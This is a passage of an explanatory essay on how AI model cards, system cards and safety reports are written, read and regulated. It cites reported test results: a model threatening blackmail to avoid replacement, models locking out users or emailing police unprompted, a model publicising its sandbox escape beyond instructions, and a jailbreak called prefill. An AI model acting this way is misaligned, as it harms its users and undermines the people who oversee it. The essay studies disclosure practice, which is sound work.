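# How the format and audience of model cards and safety reports shape what they disclose

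## What are model cards, system cards and safety reports?

Companies that develop AI publish documents about their own models. A model card describes one trained model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card describes a model together with its safeguards and how the company deploys it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, use the name "system card" for the safety document they publish when they release a model. "Safety report" is a collective name for any model card, system card or related risk report in which a developer makes claims about safety. The form is less than ten years old. It began as a one- or two-page record for small classifiers, and at least one recent example runs past 300 pages.

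### The original model card

The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which nine researchers, eight of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. They were reacting to errors discovered only after companies had put models into use. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who went on to show with other researchers that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An average accuracy figure hides this kind of failure. Electronics makers ship components with datasheets that record performance under different conditions, but machine learning had no equivalent.

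The proposed card has nine sections. The first gives basic details such as the developer, date and version. The second describes the intended uses and users, and the uses the developer rules out. The third, "factors", names the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary. For a face detector, these include skin type, camera and lighting. The next four sections cover the choice of error measures, the evaluation data, the training data and the results. The developer should break down the results by each factor and by combinations such as age and sex. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats.

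Two sample cards show why the breakdown is useful. The first covers a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for any other group. The second compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its developers worked on the problem, and version 5 performed more evenly across groups. The intended readers included software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

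Mitchell and colleagues allowed that training data might be proprietary, and accepted basic details in that case. They also expected a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. A modern system card also contains the developer's argument that the model should pass such a review.

### From one model to a whole system

In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta argued that a card for a single model leaves out too much, because the same image classifier can help flag harmful posts in one product and choose posts to recommend in another. Its pilot system card therefore covered a whole product, the ranking of the Instagram feed. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes a card with an overview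 page that diagrams the components, links to a model card for each model, and a worked example in which readers could change the input and see how the output changed. Meta hoped that both experts and ordinary users could follow it. Procope and colleagues saw a difficulty in serving everyone with one document, since details that help a reviewer may also help an attacker, and they envisaged giving different readers different levels of access. By June 2023, Meta had 22 such cards to publish (Meta, 2023).

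For a while, "system card" also had another meaning. *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposed a scorecard with 56 criteria for the results of a formal audit. Frontier developers use the term for the accounts they publish of their own models.

That usage took shape in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document of about 60 pages on the model that then powered the company's best chatbot. OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote, but it used "system" in a new sense, to mean the model plus use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It compared an early version of GPT-4, which had few safety measures, with the version it launched. More than 50 outside experts probed the model, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether it could copy itself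 and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. One of the twelve risk areas OpenAI listed was unequal treatment of groups. Much of the rest concerned deliberate misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and influence campaigns.

The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, was published on June 9, 2026 and has 319 pages. The card for the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is dated September 1 and has more than 200. It reports tests in seven areas, including cyberattack skills, the model's behavior when acting on its own, and its possible welfare. Bias and integrity together take up about seven pages. Companies also revise the cards after release. Anthropic added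 a list of corrections to the June card two days after publishing it. OpenAI (2026) published the card for its model GPT-6 Astra as a web page and amended it on September 22 and again on September 29, when it added an appendix about a new product.

### Similar names, different documents

Developers use different names for these documents. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic publish "system cards", Google mostly "model cards", and Microsoft "Transparency Notes" that serve the same purpose as a system card. Amazon's cloud business has "AI Service Cards", which AWS (2022) introduced with cards for three services, including face matching. Meta's web page *System cards* still uses the term for plain-language explanations, written for users, of whole products such as feed ranking. Even a close reader can mix the terms. In *Claude Fable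 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls the same 319-page document a system card in one place and a model card in another. Because the title is a poor guide to a document's contents, it is more useful to ask who wrote it, what it covers and when it came out.

| Document | Author | Subject | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | One trained model | With the model |
| System card | Developer | A model with its safeguards and deployment | At release, sometimes with later amendments |
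| Technical report | Developer | How the model works and performs | Usually around release |
| Safety framework | Developer | Company policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards | Ahead of the models it governs |
| Risk report | Developer | All the company's models and safeguards together | At intervals |
| Auditor's report | An outside body | Whatever the auditor had access to examine | Before or after release |

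A technical report may contain very little about how a developer built its model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The system card, which has a different purpose, appears in the same file after the appendix.

Safety frameworks are standing policies. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and a system card applies the policy to one model. The risk report is a more recent addition. Anthropic's report of August 2026 covers all of the company's models as of July 15 and discusses its safeguards in depth; each system card then records how a new model changes that overall assessment. This saves repetition, but it also spreads one argument over several documents. In the September card Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from known chemical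 and biological weapons as low but not negligible, and for the reasons it sends the reader to the risk report. (Laws in California and the European Union call for further documents, some of which the public never sees.)

### How a safety report reasons

The core of a safety report is an argument from test results to a decision. Suppose a company called Larch wants to know whether its new chatbot could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Larch's staff write 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Such a test is called an evaluation, or a dangerous-capability evaluation when it concerns severe harm. Twenty virologists take the same test and average 40 correct answers, which gives Larch a human baseline. Larch's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that does as well as the experts, so the threshold is 40.

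On the first run, the chatbot has one attempt at each question and no tools. It refuses many of them and scores 28. The staff then take a version without the training that makes it refuse, connect it to a search engine, give it ten attempts at each question and keep its best answer. This version scores 55. The extra work is called elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and other effort used to bring out a model's full ability. The new score is over the threshold, so Larch adds a filter that blocks questions about growing viruses, pays testers to attack the filter, repairs the two holes they find, and releases the chatbot. Larch describes the test, result, threshold, safeguard and decision in the system card.

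If Larch had stopped at 28, the same chatbot would have been released with no filter and a reassuring number. A different baseline could have had the same effect, since the virologists might have averaged 60 if they had been given a week and a good library.

Real reports follow this pattern with more tests and less certainty. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, on which experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks, in which the model had to plan how to obtain a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. In a fourth test, the model had to design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, while the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires all ten. Several of these scores come from a version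 of the model without refusals, for the same reason as in Larch's case.

Anthropic's policy defines the threshold in words, not by any of those scores, as whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Deciding from the scores whether a model meets that definition takes judgment, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold, applied safeguards that include real-time filters and controls on who may bypass them, and released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes the same kind of argument in a few lines. The model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each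 step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing the model.

(The 2019 paper also has "decision thresholds", but those are the cut-off scores at which a classifier answers yes. They have nothing to do with safeguards.)

A threshold defined in words rather than numbers lets the developer judge whether a model has reached it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that the model fell short of its second, higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed that conclusion. He thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition, usually well.

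### The examiner and the author are the same

In each of these cases, the company selling the product also chose the tests, ran most of them, interpreted the scores and wrote up the results. Anthropic states in the September card that it ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. Outsiders also take part in testing, but the developer still grants them access and writes the card. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR all tested the model before the November release.

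Small decisions about testing can change which model scores higher. For the September card, Anthropic updated the software for its virology test with images. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic disclosed the update and judged the differences too small to be meaningful, which is probably right. But readers know about the reversal only because Anthropic chose to publish both sets of scores.

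Mitchell and colleagues warned from the start that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also recommended outside audits. Their own smile detector at least used a public set of photographs, which a skeptical reader could download. Readers of modern system cards often cannot check results this way, because some of the most important scores come from unreleased versions of the model.

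The cards include unwelcome facts that a company would leave out if it only wanted to advertise. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", and reported that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. The form of the document, the readers it has to satisfy and what the company stands to gain or lose may all influence which of these facts a developer discloses, how exactly it states them and which it doesn't publish.

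## Who reads the public reports?

A frontier model's card reaches the readers Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, as well as competitors and criminals whom the company would rather not help. Some laws now call for separate versions, but anyone can download the public one.

### What each reader needs

Developers who build products on a model want to know where it will fail in their product. Anthropic wrote several passages of its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 for them. One reports that the model withstood 71% of attacks that hid instructions in a web page or pop-up, and 89% with Anthropic's safeguards. Another advises caution with prompts such as "take initiative". In tests where the model had access to a command line and came across serious wrongdoing by its users, such prompts often led it to lock them out of systems or to email journalists and the police. Advice like this makes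 a card longer, and it can't cover every product. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) points out that a model's protections may not survive further training by a customer, so developers also need enough detail about the tests to decide which ones to repeat.

Business buyers have narrower questions. They want to know whether their planned use is lawful and fits company policy, and whether another model would do the job better. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that a card about the model alone doesn't let a buyer judge the risks of the whole system around it. Reports written for buyers add licenses, safeguards and permitted uses, and put test results in tables that are easy to compare. The comparison may still mislead, because developers choose what to report. NTIA, a US government agency, complains in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that cards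 differ so much in breadth and depth that readers can't compare models meaningfully.

Safety researchers want much of the detail a buyer would skip, including the exact prompts, the number of attempts, full transcripts, and the changes that make a result disappear. Policymakers have little time and want to know in plain words what the model can do and how worried they should be. Reports written for them use summaries and verbal ratings and leave out most of the numbers. Journalists need a finding they can explain in a sentence, preferably one that involves an incident.

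Investors presumably look for the model's rank among its competitors and for anything that might delay a launch or bring a lawsuit. Companies therefore have reason to display benchmark scores prominently and word bad news carefully. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that staff sometimes leave out harms they have noticed because they fear legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders see the document.

Rival companies read the reports to learn methods, and developers usually respond by leaving the methods out. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, including 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For Llama 2, as NTIA notes, Meta disclosed only a "new mix" of publicly available data. NTIA doesn't know why, and it complains partly that readers can't tell whether a developer is withholding information or never recorded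 it. OpenAI, by contrast, gave competition as a reason for withholding the same kind of detail about GPT-4.

People who want to misuse a model look for attacks that work. Anthropic's Opus 4 card names two that can get past the model's refusals. One is the "prefill", in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer and lets it continue. Both techniques were already public, so naming them probably gave attackers little help. Describing a new attack, or exactly what a filter looks for, would help them more.

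### Where the needs conflict

Suppose Larch, the invented company with the 100 virology questions, prints one question in its system card along with the chatbot's answer. An outside virologist can see whether the question tests laboratory experience or textbook knowledge, which matters a great deal for what a score of 55 means. The printed answer also gives advice to anyone trying to grow the virus. And once the question is on the internet, Larch's next chatbot may learn it during training, which would make a correct answer weaker evidence of the chatbot's ability.

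Material published for researchers can also reach future models through their training data. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4 card that an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because it had trained on the transcripts released with that research. Anthropic found the behavior only in rare contexts and largely removed it.

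Companies can print part of a test item, or describe a test without giving its questions. Anthropic prints several prompts from its Opus 4 tests with passages cut. NTIA suggests giving sensitive material only to groups trusted to protect it, including governments. This works for those groups, but other specialists have to trust the score without checking it. How much to publish also depends on the subject. A developer has less reason to shorten a made-up story about office emails than a question about viruses, because the story would be of very little use to a criminal.

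A one-line risk rating causes a different problem because it doesn't explain why the rating changed. Anthropic's September card raised the rating for misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". A legislator can see that the company is more worried than before, but a specialist will ask whether the model behaved worse or the company became less sure of its tests. Anthropic briefly attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and gives its full argument in the August risk report.

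Splitting the argument across documents keeps the summary readable, but important qualifications may end up where few people look. In April 2026, Anthropic published a separate paper, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), with the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it amended the paper to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone relying on that monitoring would need to open the second document to learn this important detail.

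### Layers and short cards

One answer is a document that people can read at different levels of detail. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes such a format, developed at Google over two years with 12 teams and 22 cards. The cards describe datasets rather than models, but they address the same problem. People in the studies tended to find transparency documents opaque, whatever their background.

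Pushkarna and colleagues divide each topic into three levels of question, which they call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For sensitive personal attributes, the telescope question is whether the dataset contains any, which a tick-box can answer. The periscope question is whether the team collected each attribute on purpose. The microscope question is why the team included it and how that might affect the use of the data. Answers become more detailed from left to right, so a hurried reader can stop after the first column.

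The teams found the telescope questions easiest to answer, but the answers were of relatively little use. The microscope questions were hardest because staff had to write down reasoning they had never put into words, but those answers helped people assess risk. In one card, nearly 40% of the labels for perceived age were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether this was a defect until they spoke with the dataset's makers and learned that high levels of unknowns were fairly typical for such data. Readers of a safety report that gave only scores would similarly lack the context to interpret them.

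The format has drawbacks. Some teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset and carried its errors into their own. Others wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure. The three levels also didn't serve everyone, since the designers decided that people who only use a product need a different document.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies layering to AI test results. Its software has a summary mode, meant mainly for regulators and other non-technical readers, and a research mode that shows methods and settings. Both draw on the same records. If the record of a test lacks the prompts, the summary includes a plain sentence saying so, while a conventional summary might give only the score. Sharing records avoids having two documents that become inconsistent, but somebody still has to decide what the summary leaves out, and most people will never switch modes.

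The other answer is a separate short card. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a 2024 paper by Brooks, Huang and Mace for the Aspen Strategy Group, proposed one with six fields: the model's purpose, its data, its performance, its known limits and risks, its effects on society, and competing models from other countries. The US standards agency NIST would write the template, government departments would adapt it, and companies would adopt it voluntarily.

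To show the difference in language, Brooks and colleagues rewrote part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1. The original describes an "auto-regressive language model" trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), then refined with over 25 million synthetic examples and human feedback. The new version explains that the model predicts words from the relationships between pieces of text, and omits both figures and the names of the training methods. Brooks and colleagues accept that this would be too little for AI researchers, but think it gives policymakers enough to ask good follow-up questions.

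A less obvious danger is that the rewrite adds the claim that people did not manually monitor the base model's training, which appears nowhere in the original passage. A legislator might well base a hearing question on that claim. Simplifying a technical text means interpreting it, so someone who knows the model has to check the result.

A policy card could also add information that a model card leaves out. Brooks and colleagues describe a model that was downloaded over a million times in September 2024. Its training data came from a collection in which a 2023 study had found images of child sexual abuse. The model's card warned of "disturbing content" but did not mention this finding, which is surely what a policymaker would most want to know. But the policy card's fields for society and foreign competitors encourage companies to write about things they can't measure, and perhaps to argue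 for their own importance.

### Do readers understand the cards?

Only limited evidence exists on whether readers understand these documents. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and found that only eight came with any empirical evidence to guide or evaluate them. The Aspen proposal reports no test on policymakers. Google's reviewers graded cards on qualities such as usefulness and accountability. The teams learned from the grades what to improve, but not whether a reader had understood the dataset correctly.

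Crisan and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, gave 20 business and data analysts, none with formal training in machine learning, the standard online card for a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right weren't confident.

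The analysts then tried a redesigned card that let them type in their own sentences and see the model's answers. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. Much of the benefit came from simple changes that any static document could copy, such as stating the model's task prominently, using less jargon and adding warnings. The safety material was less well received. One participant asked how anyone would know which uses were unintended, and two worried that more guidance would create a false sense of security.

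*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person wrote two emails for or against an AI system in a supermarket, one after reading a short visual card and the other after reading a conventional report with similar content. Raters judged the emails without knowing which document each was based on.

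| Group | Email quality with report (out of 5) | With card | Average time with report | With card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The gain is large, but the measure somewhat favors the card. Raters gave high marks to emails that covered risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which the card sets out in labeled blocks. A writer can mention all four in an email and still misjudge the system. Some participants found the card too simple, and one developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

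Neither study used anything like a 300-page system card. But if analysts can misread the card for a model that does one thing, most readers of the longer documents probably do no better. Many people never open these documents and only read about them in the news.

### Two cards in the press

The Opus 4 card describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It had instructions to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the replacement's values differed.

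Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers had therefore designed the scenario to leave it only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary use. The 84% is compatible with this because it measures how often the model chose blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it.

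The headlines dropped most of the conditions. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* kept one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure in its full headline but nothing about the setup. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by calling the model unafraid to use its ability, then described the fictional company and the fabricated emails. Fortune (2025) did better, reporting the two-choice design and calling the test "highly contrived".

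Coverage also emphasized different findings than the card did. Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings involved the model obeying harmful instructions. Early versions had readily helped plan terrorist attacks when asked, partly because the company had accidentally left a dataset out of training. Anthropic believed it had largely fixed this before release. Fortune put blackmail in its headline and reported this episode lower down.

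The Mythos Preview card, published on April 7, 2026, contains another memorable story. In a safety test, the model was told to try to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computer with restricted access to the outside. It succeeded and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape on several obscure websites.

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) opened with the model reaching the internet "without authorisation". The next paragraph explained that the test had told the model to attempt an escape. This order makes the model seem to have disobeyed when it was following instructions. The opening also mentioned the posts, which did go beyond the instructions, but readers learn of that difference only later. A footnote in the card explained that the sandbox was separate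 from the system running the model, and that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights, the numbers that make up a model, so it had not fully escaped the company's control. Tech Newsday did not quote this footnote, but it did quote the one that mentioned the sandwich.

By contrast, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, thought that the headlines about cyberattacks were distracting policymakers from the question of control. The text that early reporters used also changed. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had wrongly credited to Mythos Preview.

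### Are the tests designed for headlines?

Some critics think the developers want this attention. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, described the methodology as "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, said most papers on scheming interpret cherry-picked results. Both were responding to a July 2025 report from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. The institute made a narrower criticism than Sacks did. It wanted better experiments because it took the risks seriously, and it acknowledged that some studies were well designed.

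Aengus Lynch, lead author of Anthropic's follow-up study of blackmail, told Transformer that the aim was to educate people about the risks with the most shocking demonstration possible. The team removed the model's alternatives to blackmail one by one, though the model could always accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, said the team had stated very prominently that it was a stress test, so they weren't necessarily to blame for misreadings.

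Hubinger's defense holds up fairly well for the Opus 4 card, where the conditions are on the same page as the number. But Lynch's account supports part of the charge, since a team that sets out to shock people should expect such headlines. The card's wording may also have made the conditions easier to leave out, because the 84% figure comes near the end of one paragraph and the fact that the model had only two choices comes at the end of the next. If Anthropic had written that the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs when it had no other way to avoid replacement, a journalist would have had to cut part of that sentence to omit the condition.

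## What do the public, customers and regulators each receive?

A company that publishes one model card for everybody has to leave out anything its least trusted reader should not see. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have responded by requiring several documents, some public and some confidential. Under these rules, a regulator may learn a model's exact size, while a business that builds on the model learns only a rough range and the public may learn neither.

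The European rules come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act states in broad terms what developers of general-purpose models must do, and a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did that month, must still comply with the Act in some other way.

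The code distinguishes three kinds of reader. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities check the products that other companies build on those models, especially products the Act classes as high-risk. The "downstream providers" that build these products are, in practice, the model developer's business customers.

### One form, three readers

The code's *Transparency Chapter* covers nearly all general-purpose models, with an exception for some free and open-source ones. It comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which uses crosses beside each field to show who may see the answer. The table lists some of the fields.

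| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | The same range |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Length of training | Number of days | A range in months | Nothing |
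| Screening of training data for illegal content and bias | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

Suppose Larch's chatbot has 340 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and took 2.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The AI Office may have both figures. A national authority may learn that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and that its training took on the order of 10²⁵ operations. A hospital software firm that builds on the chatbot gets the same parameter range but no figure for the training computation.

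What each reader receives depends mostly on what that reader has to do. The hospital software firm has to run the model, so it needs the hardware details. The AI Office needs the training computation figure because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Developers of such models have extra duties under the Act.

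The row on screening is harder to justify. Developers must describe how they looked for unsuitable training data, including child sexual abuse material, but only the authorities may see the description. Brooks and colleagues described a popular model whose training data came from a collection containing such images. A business building on a model like that would not learn from this form how the developer had screened the data.

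Developers must give customers the information meant for them without waiting for a request, but need only keep the information meant for authorities ready in case it is requested. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for items strictly necessary for the task at hand. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires whoever receives the requested information to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

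Customers can also ask for more than the form contains if they need it to understand what the model can and cannot do. The developer must reply within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. Members of the public have no such right, but they get an address for inquiries and, under a separate provision of the Act, a summary of the training data. The *Transparency Chapter* only encourages developers to consider publishing the rest.

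The form has no field for evaluation results. It covers what the model is, how the developer built it and what it is for, often very briefly. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 200 for the reasons for the main training choices. Larch could complete every field without mentioning the virology test. A customer who wanted figures on how often the model withstood hidden instructions, like those in the Claude Opus 4 card, would have to ask for them or look in the public card.

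### The Model Report

For models with systemic risk, the test results go into a separate Model Report. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories give this report to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the EU market. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to do this.

The core of the report is the developer's justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the conditions that would undermine it. Disclosing those conditions would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's public card, at least for the AI Office. The developer must also supply all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines.

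Larch's report would therefore have to include both the score of 55 from the version without refusals and the 28 from the first run. It would explain the search engine and the ten attempts, give the virologists' average of 40, compare the risk with and without the filter, and describe the filter's limitations. If Larch had used no outside evaluator, it would have to justify that. The report would also outline how Larch planned to develop the chatbot over the next six months and how future versions might differ.

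Developers must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This makes it harder to show only the most flattering examples, and it lets the AI Office judge whether the developer has interpreted the score correctly. But five samples will often miss a rare problem. If 5% of a model's answers in a large test are dangerous, the chance that five random samples include at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 60 samples it would be about 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

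The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with the main justification. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines that justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

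Much less of this has to reach the public. Under Measure 10.2 of the chapter, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure does not require them to mark or explain the gaps. They do not need to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Reference models can include those already on the market when the code came out.

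So the code doesn't guarantee a public safety report for every powerful model. The condition is also somewhat circular for outsiders, who would need to know the risks to argue that publication was necessary to assess them. For Larch, it might well be enough to publish a paragraph stating that tests had found an elevated biological risk and that a filter now reduced it. The two scores, the baseline and the sample answers could stay with the AI Office.

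The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine developers for incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

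The power to request documents is of limited use without people who can interpret them. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to track developments at the frontier. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the office now does this work, because its document requests and the replies may remain confidential.

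### California's SB 53

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law's main duties produce four kinds of document.

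| Document | Who must write it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
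| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

A smaller company's transparency report can be very short. It must give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

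"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. A developer could meet the requirement without mentioning unequal error rates, which were the main concern of the original model card.

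The law lets companies put the required information in a system card or model card, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to write a new kind of document. It sets no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so either Anthropic's 319-page card or a few pages that name the assessments and state their results could satisfy it. The law adds a duty to publish by a deadline, but a company has some discretion over when a modified model needs a new report, because its own framework describes how it decides whether the model has changed enough.

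### False statements and redactions

The law also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. Large frontier developers may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

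Both conditions have to hold. Suppose that Larch's model is large enough for the law to apply, and that Larch publishes the score of 28 and concludes that the chatbot can't give experts' help to a beginner. If its staff sincerely believed this but had never tried the model without refusals, a court would have to decide whether relying on such a weak test was reasonable. If they already had the score of 55 in a drawer, the exception would be very hard to claim. The rule covers statements rather than silence, but leaving out the 55 could make the published 28 misleading. (It might also persuade a cautious lawyer that Larch should publish no score at all.)

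California law allows Larch to redact details when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If Larch blacked out a question about growing a virus, it would have to indicate that it had removed a test question to protect public safety. An investigator could later ask to see the original.

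Marking what a public report leaves out is better than omitting it silently, but readers still don't know whether the missing material would make the conclusion more or less worrying. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the evaluation group METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development.

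Anthropic's redactions also limited the detail METR could give about its own estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the information was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety as well as profit. Still, the public report was misleadingly reassuring on this point, and careful reading would not have revealed this.

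### Models that stay inside the company

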